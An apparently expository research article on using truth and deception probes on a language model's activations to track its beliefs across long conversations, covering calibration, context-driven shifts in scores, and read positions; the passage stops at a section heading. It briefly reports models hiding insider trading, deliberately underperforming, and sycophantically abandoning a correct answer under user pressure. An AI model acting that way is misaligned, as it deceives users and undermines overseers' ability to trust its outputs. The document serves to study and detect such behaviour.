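# Activation probes over long conversations as evidence of what a language model believes

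## What truth and deception probes are, and how they are run over a conversation

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a larger neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, rather than the text it produces. Researchers use probes to find out what information a language model carries at some point in its computation, such as a word's part of speech or whether a sentence is true. A truth probe separates true statements from false ones, and a deception probe separates honest replies from dishonest ones. Both are meant to detect any contradiction between a model's output and the information inside it. A person who sees only the output would miss such a contradiction, because a language model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one.

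The original work fitted these probes on single sentences or single replies. A more ambitious use runs the same probe over a whole conversation and treats changes in its score as a record of what the model believes at each turn. Judging that use requires knowing how the scores are computed.

### From text to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention brings information from other positions in the text into each vector, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the vectors separately. The layer adds its result to the vector it received, so information accumulates from layer to layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

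An activation is the vector at one token and one layer. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) examines LLaMA3-8B most closely, a model whose activations each have 4,096 numbers. It uses activations from layer 12, where those for true and false statements were furthest apart.

Conversational language models use causal attention, so the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Nothing a user writes in turn 5 can alter the activations of turn 2, which makes a turn-by-turn record possible. But all the earlier text can influence a token's activation, so a sentence that appears word for word in turn 1 and again in turn 6 has different activations in the two places.

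A linear probe turns an activation into a single number:

s = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The outcome s is the probe score, which can be any positive or negative number. To get something between 0 and 1, researchers apply the logistic function:

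p = 1/(1 + e^(-s))

A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, a score of 2 gives about 0.88 and a score of -2 about 0.12. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Training usually sets w and b by logistic regression, which picks the values that make the correct labels of the training examples most probable. After that the probe stays fixed, and scoring a new token takes one multiplication and one addition per number in the vector. The output p is between 0 and 1, but it may not be accurate as a probability on text unlike the training text.

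A probe gives a yes-or-no verdict only once someone picks a threshold for its scores. The false positive rate is the share of negative examples that score above the threshold; for a deception probe, this is the share of honest replies it flags. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a deception probe gives two lies scores of 3 and 1, and two honest replies scores of 2 and 0. The lie scores higher in three of the four pairs of a lie and an honest reply, so the AUROC is 0.75. A threshold of 1.5 would catch one lie and flag one honest reply, for a false positive rate of 50%. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUROC near 0 means the probe separates the two groups well but ranks them in reverse. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to every score wouldn't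 change it, but a threshold of 1.5 would then flag every reply.

### Truth probes on single statements

The method that Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed needs no labels at all. They called it contrast-consistent search. For each yes-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, they wrote out the text twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the last token of each version, by default in the last layer. From every "Yes" activation they subtracted the average of all "Yes" activations, and did the same on the "No" side, so that the probe could not simply detect which word came last. Then they fitted a linear probe with two penalties. If p(yes) and p(no) are its outputs for the two versions, the first penalty is

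[p(yes) - (1 - p(no))]²

which is zero when the two add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy this perfectly, so the second penalty, the square of the smaller of the two outputs, pushes one of them towards 0.

Across ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias towards one label. Burns and colleagues also placed a series of wrongly answered questions before the test question. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result is the earliest hint in this literature that a probe might still track the truth when the context makes the model's output less accurate. The evidence is modest, because the prefix did not mislead most of the other models and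 Burns and colleagues did not test on active lying. Only one of their six models, GPT-J, was a purely left-to-right generator of the kind now used in chat assistants, and the probe's accuracy on it was 61.7%.

Because the method uses no labels, its penalties do not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each test set under whichever of the two readings gave the higher accuracy. The penalties also do not guarantee that the direction has anything to do with truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that once the difference between the "Yes" and "No" wording is removed, the most prominent remaining feature may not be the knowledge the probe is meant to find.

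Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, returned to labelled data. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, fed them to a model one at a time and recorded the activation at the final word. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it was not a linear probe in the sense above. When they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, its average accuracy was 71% with one base model and 83% with the other. On 245 sentences that one of the models had written, the classifier was right only about 60% of the time, depending on the layer, with the usual cut-off of 0.5, and it called far too many sentences true. The best cut-off was between 0.81 and 0.91, which shows that the classifier's scores shifted even between template sentences and single sentences written by a model.

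Reading activations at the final word was a convention, but Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for evidence of where to read them. They gave LLaMA-2 models prompts such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and the same prompt with Toronto instead of Chicago. They stored the activations from the Toronto version, then ran the Chicago version again, swapping in one stored activation at a time to see whether the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Apart from swaps at the city name and the end of the prompt, the ones that moved the answer were at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. The models seem to collect information about a clause at its closing punctuation, and Marks and Tegmark read their probes there.

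They also tried an even simpler probe, in which w is the average activation of the true statements minus the average of the false ones. On the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" and its reverse) classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy. Adding such a direction to the activations of a false statement could make the model label it true, which is better evidence than accuracy alone that the model uses the direction. However, probes trained only on affirmative sentences did poorly on sentences containing "not".

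Bürger and colleagues explained why by finding two directions in the activations at a statement's final token. One points from false to true for every statement. The other does so for affirmative statements but points from true to false for negated ones. A probe fitted on affirmative sentences learns a blend of the two, a mistake that can't be detected from its training data. The general direction separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements, meaning that it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Their full method, fitted only on simple statements, then classified 49 lies and 55 truthful replies from short role-play scenes with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 79% for plain logistic regression. This is the most encouraging result for using probes fitted on isolated sentences in dialogue, but these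 scenes end after one reply.

It is less clear why a model would have such a direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) used a one-layer toy model to show one way it can arise. In the training text, true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones, so a network predicts later words better if it represents whether the text so far is true or false. If something similar happens in large models, their truth signal has been tied to the surrounding text since it first formed.

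### Deception probes, and how their target differs

The best-known deception probes come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main one works. The training data pair the same factual statement with two opposite instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues supply the statement as the model's reply, so the reply has the same words under both instructions. They then train a logistic regression to tell, from the activations on individual tokens of the reply, which instruction came before it. They leave out the last five tokens so that the text stops before the fact is complete, as in "The blue whale is the...", which keeps the probe from learning whether the statement is true.

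Natarajan and colleagues report that this probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests in which a model hid insider trading or deliberately underperformed, but it also flagged some completely honest replies. In their own tests on a smaller model, with the same default instructions, the average AUROC over ten datasets was 0.689. On one set of questions, where the model knew the facts and was under pressure to lie, the AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing.

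Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained another probe on short role-play scenes in which a character has a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it for Llama 3.3 70B and obtained an AUROC of 0.941 on false answers that the model gave while playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. The system prompt alone revealed the correct label in that test, so the score overstates how well the probe works.

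A truth probe is meant to detect whether a claim is true, and a deception probe whether the speaker is being dishonest in making it. Falsehood and dishonesty usually occur together, which is why people confuse the two probes, but either can occur without the other in ordinary cases. Suppose a model has learned the wrong birth year for a minor painter and repeats it when asked. The statement is false but not deceptive, so both probes should give low scores. In practice the truth probe may well fail here, because it reads only the activations, and if the model has stored the wrong year, they may resemble those for a true statement. Now suppose an estate agent knows that a house has termites and tells a buyer who asks about insects that the last inspection found none. If the inspector did miss them, the reply is true but dishonest, so both probes should give high scores.

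Measuring honesty also requires a standard other than the facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models contradict themselves under pressure, uses the answers that a model gives consistently across related questions. Belief might require more than this consistency.

A probe may also track neither truth nor deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) observes that the label in the instruction-pair design is, strictly, "the instruction was deceptive". In a control experiment in that paper, probes could still tell the instructions apart when the replies stated nothing that could be a lie. A high AUROC on that task therefore does not by itself show that a probe detects lying. Knowing what a probe tracks matters a good deal over a conversation, because a falling truth score and a rising deception score look similar on a chart but would mean different things.

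### Running a probe along a transcript

To score a conversation, a researcher takes the finished transcript, adds the markers that the model's chat format places around each message, and runs the whole text through the model, a step called replay. One pass is enough because, with causal attention, each token's activation depends only on the text up to that point. The probe then scores every token, in the user's messages as well as the model's. The researcher chooses which tokens count (the read position), combines their scores into one per turn (pooling), and plots the turn scores in order. The resulting line is called the belief trajectory.

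Replay works on any text, whoever wrote it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), for example, trains and applies its probes by replaying stored prompts and responses, which it calls "teacher forcing". If the probed model wrote the replies itself, they are on-policy, and replaying the exact same tokens reproduces the original activations, apart from rounding. If another model or a person wrote them, the activations show how the probed model processes words it might never have produced. von Klinski and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study that placed false statements in the user's message, because that setup leaves open whether the model would have made those statements. The difference is large for a conversation in which the assistant gives in to a user, since with borrowed replies it was another model or a person who gave in.

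In turn 1 of an invented six-turn conversation, a user asks whether sound travels faster in air or in water, and the model correctly answers that it travels more than four times as fast in water. In turn 2 the user objects that water is denser and so must slow sound down. The model keeps its answer and explains that water's resistance to compression outweighs the effect of its density. In turn 3 the user claims to be a retired sonar engineer and insists that the textbook figures apply only in laboratories. The model repeats its answer but concedes that conditions matter. In turn 4 the user asks for help with a debate, and the model opens a speech with "Sound travels faster in air than in water." In turn 5 the user says the question is clearly open, and the model agrees that sources differ. In turn 6 the user asks the original question again. The model is no longer writing a speech, but it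 answers, "Sound travels faster in air than in water."

Suppose a truth probe, read at the end of each reply, gives a high score in turn 1 and a low one in turn 6. The probe scores claims, and the claim in turn 6 is the opposite of the claim in turn 1. A model that still represented the right answer and was merely going along with the user could therefore produce this drop, so the drop doesn't show that the user changed the model's mind. If the score stayed high in turn 6 instead, that might mean the model had come to treat the false claim as true, or only that the probe no longer worked so far into a conversation. The score in turn 4 is hard to interpret for a different reason, because the false sentence there is part of a speech the user requested.

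None of the training sets described above contains anything like turn 6. Azaria and Mitchell noted in 2023 that they had collected activations one sentence at a time, and that in a longer response the activations would carry traces of both correct and incorrect statements. They suggested subtracting the activation after the previous statement from the activation after the current one, and training the classifier on these differences as well. In 2026, von Klinski and colleagues still tested only single turns and left long conversations to future work. The probe applies the same w and b in turn 6 as in turn 1, but by turn 6 the activations reflect several hundred tokens of argument. A probe fitted on one-sentence inputs may not measure the same thing there, or measure it on the same scale.

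## How a growing context changes the activations and the meaning of a score

A probe score of 2 means the same thing in turn 1 and turn 6 only if claims with that score are true equally often in both turns. A longer context can change how often they are true in several ways. One extra number is enough to correct for some of these changes, but others require a new probe.

### Checking calibration at each length

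A probe is calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 80% of the claims it scores at 0.8 are true. To check this, a researcher sorts labelled claims into bins by probability and plots a reliability curve, which shows the share of true claims in each bin against the bin's average probability. The points for a calibrated probe lie on the diagonal. If only 60% of the claims in a bin with an average probability of 0.8 are true, the point for that bin lies below the diagonal.

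Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the curve into one number. It is the average gap between probability and frequency, with each bin weighted by its share of the claims:

ECE = Σ (n_k/N) · |average probability in bin k - share true in bin k|

Suppose 60 of 100 claims fall in a bin with an average probability of 0.9, and the other 40 fall in a bin with an average of 0.2. If 75% of the claims in the higher bin and 20% of those in the lower bin are true, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

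The Brier score needs no bins and is the average of (p - y)², where y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A perfect probe scores 0, and a probe that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25. On a set where half the claims are true, the constant probe has an ECE of 0 even though it can't tell true claims from false ones. The Brier score penalises this, so the two measures can rank probes differently. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe that predicts whether a model's physics answers are sensitive to misleading shortcuts had a better Brier score than a measure based on the model's own uncertainty (0.204 against 0.214), but a worse ECE.

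For a conversation, these measures have to be computed separately for each range of context lengths, for instance up to 100 tokens, 100 to 1,000, and above 1,000. Otherwise errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a probe outputs 0.6 for each of 100 claims in short contexts, of which 80 are true, and for each of 100 claims in long contexts, of which 40 are true. Overall, 60% of the claims are true, so the ECE is 0, even though it is 0.2 within each range.

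The bands should also contain the same proportion of true claims. A probe trained on equal numbers of true and false statements has a constant term that reflects that proportion. If 90% of the claims in late turns were true, a calibrated score would have to be higher there by ln 9, about 2.2, even if the activations for true and false claims hadn't changed. Placing the same claims in every band removes the problem. Ten bins of 20 claims require 200 labelled claims per band, and the share of true claims in each bin still has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points.

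Nobody appears to have published a curve showing how a truth probe's reliability changes with token count. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence. It tested probes trained on single factual statements on question-and-answer pairs, either alone or after several worked examples. With Llama-3.1-8B, the examples generally made the probes better at separating right answers from wrong ones but didn't reliably improve calibration. On some tasks where the prompt supplied a passage containing the answer, separation improved and calibration got worse, which Bao and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. Replacing three of five correct examples with wrong ones made almost no difference on exam questions, so the probes seem to have scored the final answer rather than the general truthfulness of the prompt. But each added example changes both the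 length and the content of the context, so the results don't isolate the effect of length. The prompts also contain no argument between a user and a model.

### Shift, scale and direction

Suppose a probe gives a true claim a score of +2 and a false claim a score of -2 when each stands alone, corresponding to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. A researcher then places both claims after a long conversation and scores them again.

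| Change | True claim | False claim | Probabilities | AUROC | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | -2 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 1 | None |
| Shift of -3 | -1 | -5 | 0.27 and 0.01 | 1 | New constant |
| Scale halved | +1 | -1 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 1 | New slope |
| Direction reversed | -2 | +2 | 0.12 and 0.88 | 0 | New probe |

The shift is the easiest to mistake for a change of belief. It lowers the log-odds of the true and false claims equally, so the probe still ranks them correctly and AUROC doesn't change. But the true claim's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.27, and anyone who tracked only that claim might conclude that the model had abandoned it. The Brier score rises from 0.014 to 0.267, which is worse than always answering 0.5.

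All three changes follow from the formula s = w·h + b. If the context adds the same vector d to every activation, every score shifts by w·d. If the context stretches or shrinks the difference between true and false activations, the gap between their scores changes in proportion. If it rotates that difference away from w, the gap is multiplied by the cosine of the angle. A rotation of 60 degrees therefore halves the gap, and the average scores become +1 and -1, as they do when the scale is halved. AUROC can still differ between the two cases because individual claims scatter around the averages. When the scale shrinks, the scatter shrinks with the gap and the ranking doesn't change. A rotation can narrow the gap without reducing the scatter, so more false claims score above true ones. At 90 degrees the probe does no better than chance, and beyond that it ranks claims in reverse, which can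 happen during role-play.

A high AUROC within each length band doesn't make scores comparable between bands, and reading a trajectory involves comparing scores across lengths. Suppose a true claim scores +2 and a false claim scores -2 in a short context, and a long context shifts both scores by -5, to -3 and -7. AUROC is 1 within each band but 0.75 over all four scores, because the true claim in the long context scores below the false claim in the short one.

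Real contexts can change both the level and the order of scores. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) measured the probability that models assign to their own answers, which raises the same problem even though it isn't a probe score. Moving an answer from a bare context to a slot labelled "Guess:" raised the average probability from 0.149 to 0.732. AUROC also rose in all 20 settings, which a uniform shift or rescaling alone could not have caused.

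To correct a shift, the researcher adds a constant c to every score at the affected length. A modest set of labelled claims is enough to estimate c. If the claims come in matched pairs, one true and one false, the researcher doesn't need to know which is which, because the midpoint of the scores gives the shift. In the example the midpoint is -3, so c is +3. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) used recentring to correct a similar bias in models' own answers, which raised the accuracy of a model with 1.7 billion parameters from 52.5% to 70.9%.

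A change of scale needs a slope as well:

p = 1/(1 + e^(-(a·s + c)))

This method is called Platt scaling. In the example with the halved scale, a = 2 restores the original probabilities. Estimating a requires labelled true and false claims with a range of scores, because the slope is hard to estimate from claims that all score near zero. As long as a is positive, the ranking of the claims doesn't change, so adjusting a and c can't improve a poor AUROC.

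If the direction that separates true from false claims changes, the probe needs a new weight for every number in the activation. The labelled claims used to refit it must appear in long contexts, and those contexts must vary enough that the new probe doesn't learn some other feature of them. If the scores have reversed perfectly, a negative slope could in principle correct them, but the researcher would first have to know which turns had reversed. Refitting can work well when truth can still be read from the activations. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe fitted on a mixture of contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000 in the final layer of the main model tested, though it had more training data than the probe that failed, including labelled examples from the contexts where that probe had failed. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) likewise found that probes for the correctness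 of generated answers transferred poorly to other tasks, although linear probes trained and tested within each task still performed well. An old probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the information.

### How context rotates and stretches the truth vector

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) made the most direct measurements in *How Context Shapes Truth*, using four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B). For each statement, they wrote prompts that told the model to answer "Yes" or "No", with and without a relevant passage. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, then subtracted the activation for the false answer from the activation for the true answer to get a truth vector. They measured the angle θ between the truth vectors with and without the passage, and the ratio of their lengths.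 The average passage length ranged from 51 to 658 words across eight sets of statements.

The two vectors were roughly at right angles in the early layers. The angle between them fell sharply in the middle layers but never reached zero. It was smallest near layer 15 in Llama and Mistral and between layers 20 and 25 in the smaller models. In later layers it levelled off for most sets of statements and rose again for some. Added context is therefore likely to disrupt a probe in the middle layers less than one near the input.

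Context usually lengthened the truth vector slightly. The ratio of its new length to its original length was between 1.01 and 1.34 in Llama's final layer and between 0.85 and 1.18 in Mistral's. A longer vector can still produce a smaller gap between probe scores if it also rotates. For a probe whose weights point along the original truth vector, the gap is multiplied by the length ratio times cos θ, where θ is the angle of rotation. For example, a vector that grows by 20% and rotates by 60 degrees leaves 60% of the original gap.

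Passages that contradicted what a model had stored rotated the truth vector further than passages that agreed with it. This is the most relevant result for a conversation in which a user argues against a correct answer. In three of the four models, however, the vector was longer with agreeing passages. In Llama, for instance, it was 1.34 times its original length with agreeing passages and 1.20 times with contradicting ones. The contradicting passages averaged 82 words and the agreeing ones 51, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of passage length from that of content.

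These angles don't translate directly into probe scores, for two reasons. First, Adarsh and colleagues compared prompts that told the model to choose different answers, so their vectors contain the difference between "Yes" and "No" as well as the difference between true and false. Second, subtracting one activation from the other cancels anything the context adds to both. Their method therefore measures changes in scale and direction but can't detect such a shift, which is the change most likely to produce a smooth rise or fall in a trajectory.

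A short instruction can also change the geometry of the activations. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained some probes on plain statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", and others on the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". In Llama-3.1-8B, the weights of the two kinds of probe were almost at right angles for simple facts and their negations. The result held when they replaced the final colon with a full stop so that both kinds of prompt ended in the same token. Probes trained with differently worded instructions had closely aligned weights, so the presence of an instruction to judge the statement seems to matter more than its wording.

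The old probe may still work despite the near-perpendicular weights, since many different weightings can separate the same two groups in 4,096 dimensions. When Poulis and colleagues applied the plain-statement probes to prompts with the instruction, AUROC dropped sharply at only some layers for simple facts and negations, but at all layers for statements that required counting cities in a list. However, including instructions in both training and test prompts raised the average AUROC of a probe trained on one-step sums from 0.96 to 1.0 on the city statements at layer 25.

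In the invented conversation about the speed of sound, the user's objection in turn 2 is an implicit request to check the answer. It may therefore change the activations much as the question "Is the following correct?" does, before the user offers any persuasive evidence.

Bürger and colleagues explained why probes do poorly on negated statements. This weakness depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues found an almost perfect reversal at layers 4 to 10, which disappeared in the middle layers. A conversation full of corrections contains many negations, so an early-layer probe's score could dip whenever the model writes "that isn't right", regardless of what the model represents as true.

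### What length itself might do

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) lists long contexts and multi-turn data among the settings where probes perform poorly. Length alone is likely to cause problems, for several mechanical reasons.

A growing context can change activations by spreading attention over more tokens. Each attention head at a token distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones. An even distribution would give each token 0.02 in a text of 50 tokens and 0.0002 in a text of 5,000. Actual attention is uneven, and a model can still concentrate on one relevant sentence, but as the conversation grows, more tokens can take weight from that sentence. No one seems to have measured how much this dilution alone changes a truth probe's scores.

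Position may also change a probe's score. A probe fitted on statements of 10 or 20 tokens has seen activations from only the first few positions, so nothing in its training penalises weights that also respond to position. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) isolates positional effects by feeding a model the same token repeatedly, so any differences along the sequence must come from position. It finds that changes to positional information propagate through the whole computation, which means they can reach whichever layer a probe reads.

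Activations may also change in size. Suppose w·h is 12 for a true claim and 8 for a false one, and b is -10, so the scores are +2 and -2. If every activation becomes 20% longer, the scores become +4.4 and -0.4, because w·h grows and b doesn't. The gap between the scores grows by 20%, and their midpoint moves from 0 to +2. Rescaling each activation to a fixed length before scoring it would prevent this.

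The available measurements don't establish that activations grow in size over a conversation. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) found that the activation of the very first token is about 14 times as long as typical later ones in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. It was also identical across prompts, since each prompt began with the same start marker. This is a good reason to leave the first token out of any average, but it isn't evidence of growth between turn 1 and turn 6. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) tracked changes with context length. In models that process tables with a form of attention that needs less compute, the internal state drifted in both size and direction as the context grew past the 1,000 rows used in training, and performance fell as the direction drifted. Standard chat models don't compress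 their context into a state of this kind, so the same drift may not occur in them, but the finding is a reason to measure both size and direction.

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, ran two experiments that tested probes on contexts unlike those they were trained on. They gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers and trained small neural networks on its activations to predict the range in which its next number would fall. In the first experiment, they trained one probe on series of 10 to 20 numbers and another on series of 3 to 40. The first probe's intervals were only slightly less accurate on lengths outside its training range. But even the longest series had only 40 numbers, so this doesn't show that probes stay accurate over conversations of thousands of tokens. Accuracy fell much more in the second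 experiment, which changed the content. A well-calibrated 90% interval contains 90% of the numbers the model goes on to generate. When a probe trained on synthetic series was tested on real ones, its 90% intervals contained 67.7% of those numbers, against 88.5% for a probe trained on real data. The real series also covered a much wider range of magnitudes, which probably explains much of the drop.

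Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, studied whether a model keeps track of which task belongs to which person or thing. Each prompt assigned eight tasks, inserted 64 random tokens and then asked about one of the assignments. They trained a linear probe to read the answer from the activations, and detected wrong answers with a score based on whether the probe agreed with the model's output. They then froze the probe and changed the prompts. With distractor prose that the probe had not been trained on, the score had a higher AUROC than the model's own confidence on all six models, by 0.032 to 0.184. With an unfamiliar amount of interference, the advantage was 0.040 to 0.134. With both changes combined, the score was still better than confidence on five models but was worse by 0.149 on the sixth.

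This is good evidence that unfamiliar filler doesn't automatically break a linear probe, but weaker evidence about scores over a conversation. The probe's advantage is relative to the model's confidence, which may have deteriorated, and AUROC doesn't change if all the scores shift by the same amount. The probe also targeted an assignment stated in the prompt, not the truth of a claim. Ravulapalli and colleagues also report that when a later instruction replaced an earlier assignment, the probe's accuracy on the model's wrong answers fell close to the baseline, which matters for any conversation that contains corrections.

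### Separating length from content

A researcher can separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of its content by scoring the same true and false claims in three settings: alone, after the actual conversation, and after unrelated filler text with the same number of tokens. The filler should have the same division into user and assistant messages, because the chat markers are part of the context. The change in scores from the claims alone to the claims after filler measures the effect of a context of that length, and the change from filler to the actual conversation measures the effect of the content.

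Suppose a probe gives the claim that sound travels faster in water a score of +2 and the claim that it travels faster in air a score of -2 when each appears alone. After filler they score +1 and -3, and after the six-turn conversation they both score -1. Length lowered both scores by 1 but left the gap between them at 4, and the conversation's content closed that gap. If the researcher had scored only the true claim, its fall from +2 to -1 would have looked like the result of a single process.

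Adarsh and colleagues ran a version of this control on their truth vectors. They replaced each relevant passage with filler of the same word count: random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense or paragraphs from Wikipedia. A passage that contradicted stored knowledge rotated the truth vector 18 to 22 degrees more than filler did in Llama, and 15 to 17 degrees more in Mistral, so content clearly has its own effect in these two models. The difference was smaller in the others. It was 2 to 5 degrees in SmolLM. In Qwen it was 6 to 9 degrees against the three kinds of nonsense, and there was no difference against Wikipedia text. When the passage agreed with stored knowledge, Wikipedia filler rotated Llama's vector about 7 degrees more than the passage did.

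Subtracting the reported differences from the reported ratios in the same results gives a rough estimate of how filler changes the separation between true and false. In Llama's final layer, the truth vector was about 0.95 times its length without context when the Wikipedia filler averaged 51 words, and about 1.31 times when it averaged 458 words. In SmolLM, the corresponding figures were 1.03 and 0.91. The statements differed as well as the filler, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length, but they are a reason not to assume that neutral text has no effect or the same effect in every model.

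No filler is perfectly neutral. Texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens, and a string of random letters usually breaks into more tokens than an ordinary word. Random characters are also a strange input, while Wikipedia paragraphs introduce their own subjects. *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?* (2024) instead shuffles the earlier text and measures how much the later activations change. Shuffling keeps the length and the words the same and changes only their order, but a shuffled conversation about sound would still contain words about water and air. Using two or three kinds of filler shows whether a result depends on the choice.

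The claims can also change as a conversation proceeds, with later turns often containing longer and more complex statements than the opening answer. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about the number of cities in a list of two items. Its AUROC on lists of five was 0.57, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. They point out that their harder statements were also longer, so the experiment doesn't fully separate difficulty from length.

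If the false claims in a test set mostly come late, a probe that responds only to position will appear to detect falsehood. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), no single probe was better at locating the step where a chain of reasoning failed than a rule that used only the length of the text. In the smaller of two models, a probe trained specifically for this task did worse than the rule in all ten runs. A truth probe tested on conversations in which a user gradually talks a model into an error should likewise be compared with a classifier that receives only the token count.

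## Where in a turn the probe is read

Probe scores can differ widely within one turn. An activation reflects only the text so far, and the model also uses it to predict what comes next, so the position where the probe is read limits what its score can measure.

Take turn 3 of the conversation about the speed of sound. Suppose the user writes, "I was a sonar engineer for thirty years, and those textbook figures only apply in laboratories." The model replies, "Sound still travels faster in water than in air. You're right that conditions matter." A researcher could read the probe at six places:

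| Read position | In turn 3 | What the model has seen by then |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the user's message | The full stop after "laboratories" | The earlier turns and the user's claim |
| Token before the answer | The marker that opens the reply | The same, plus the cue to reply |
| Every token of the reply | "Sound", "still", "travels" and so on | A growing part of the reply |
| Last token of a claim | The full stop after "air" | The claim, but not the concession |
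| End-of-turn token | The marker after "matter." | The whole reply |
| Answer to an added question | "No", after "Did you lie?" | The whole reply and the question |

### Before the reply

At the full stop after "laboratories", the model hasn't started its reply. Marks and Tegmark found evidence that models collect information about a clause at its closing punctuation. This should apply to users' sentences too, so a truth probe read here probably scores the user's claim. A low score would suggest that the model represents the claim as false, but it wouldn't show whether the model is about to disagree with the user or give in. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false claim. They excluded the user's message because a probe could otherwise succeed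 by detecting only whether the claim was false.

A probe can be read at the final token of the prompt, after the chat markers that follow the user's message and just before the model chooses the first word of its answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions freely and trained probes to predict whether the answers were correct. At this token, the probes' AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.82 in their main comparisons. They suggest that the activation reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. The score can't depend on which answer the model goes on to give, because if the model samples a right and a wrong reply to the same prompt, the activation before both is identical.

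In turn 3, then, the score before the reply is the same whether the model repeats its answer or abandons it. This is partly an advantage for a belief trajectory, since the wording of the reply can't affect the score. *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception* (2025) points out that an early reading can also prevent a false answer from reaching the user.

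A probe read just before the answer may track the model's confidence more than the truth. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on multiple-choice questions. Activations just before the answer predicted the model's stated confidence, but separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59 at best. Activations at the end of the question, before the answer options, carried almost no information about confidence. If the score just before each reply falls over a conversation, it could therefore mean that the model has become less sure of an answer it still gives.

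### Every token of the reply

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe scores every token of the reply and averages the scores. But most tokens don't complete a claim. "Sound still travels faster in" is not yet true or false, but a truth probe returns a number for it anyway. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which probes confidently label words such as "the", "city" and "of" before any claim has been made. A token-by-token chart of turn 3 could likewise have peaks and dips at words that don't complete a claim.

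A probe trained at one position may also lose accuracy at others. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a truth direction fitted at the last token of each text in a LLaMA model had an AUROC of 0.957 when scored at that token. When the same direction scored every token, AUROC fell by 0.016 if the scores were averaged and by 0.051 if the highest was used. The experiment did not include a direction fitted on all tokens, so the loss may come from training and reading the probe on different tokens.

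Whether a probe should read every token in a turn or only the last depends on where the evidence lies. Bajwa and Poesio compared the options on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes that judged whether real conversations had high stakes reached AUROCs of 0.737 to 0.774 when they used every token, against about 0.69 when they used only the last. For sycophancy, last-token probes did better. The replies followed a template in which usually only the last word echoed or contradicted the user, so averaging over all the tokens diluted the evidence. The best last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.879 on arithmetic questions, a subject outside its training data. Bajwa and Poesio did not check whether their sycophancy probes simply detected the echo, which also occurs when a model agrees with a user who is right.

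### The end of a claim

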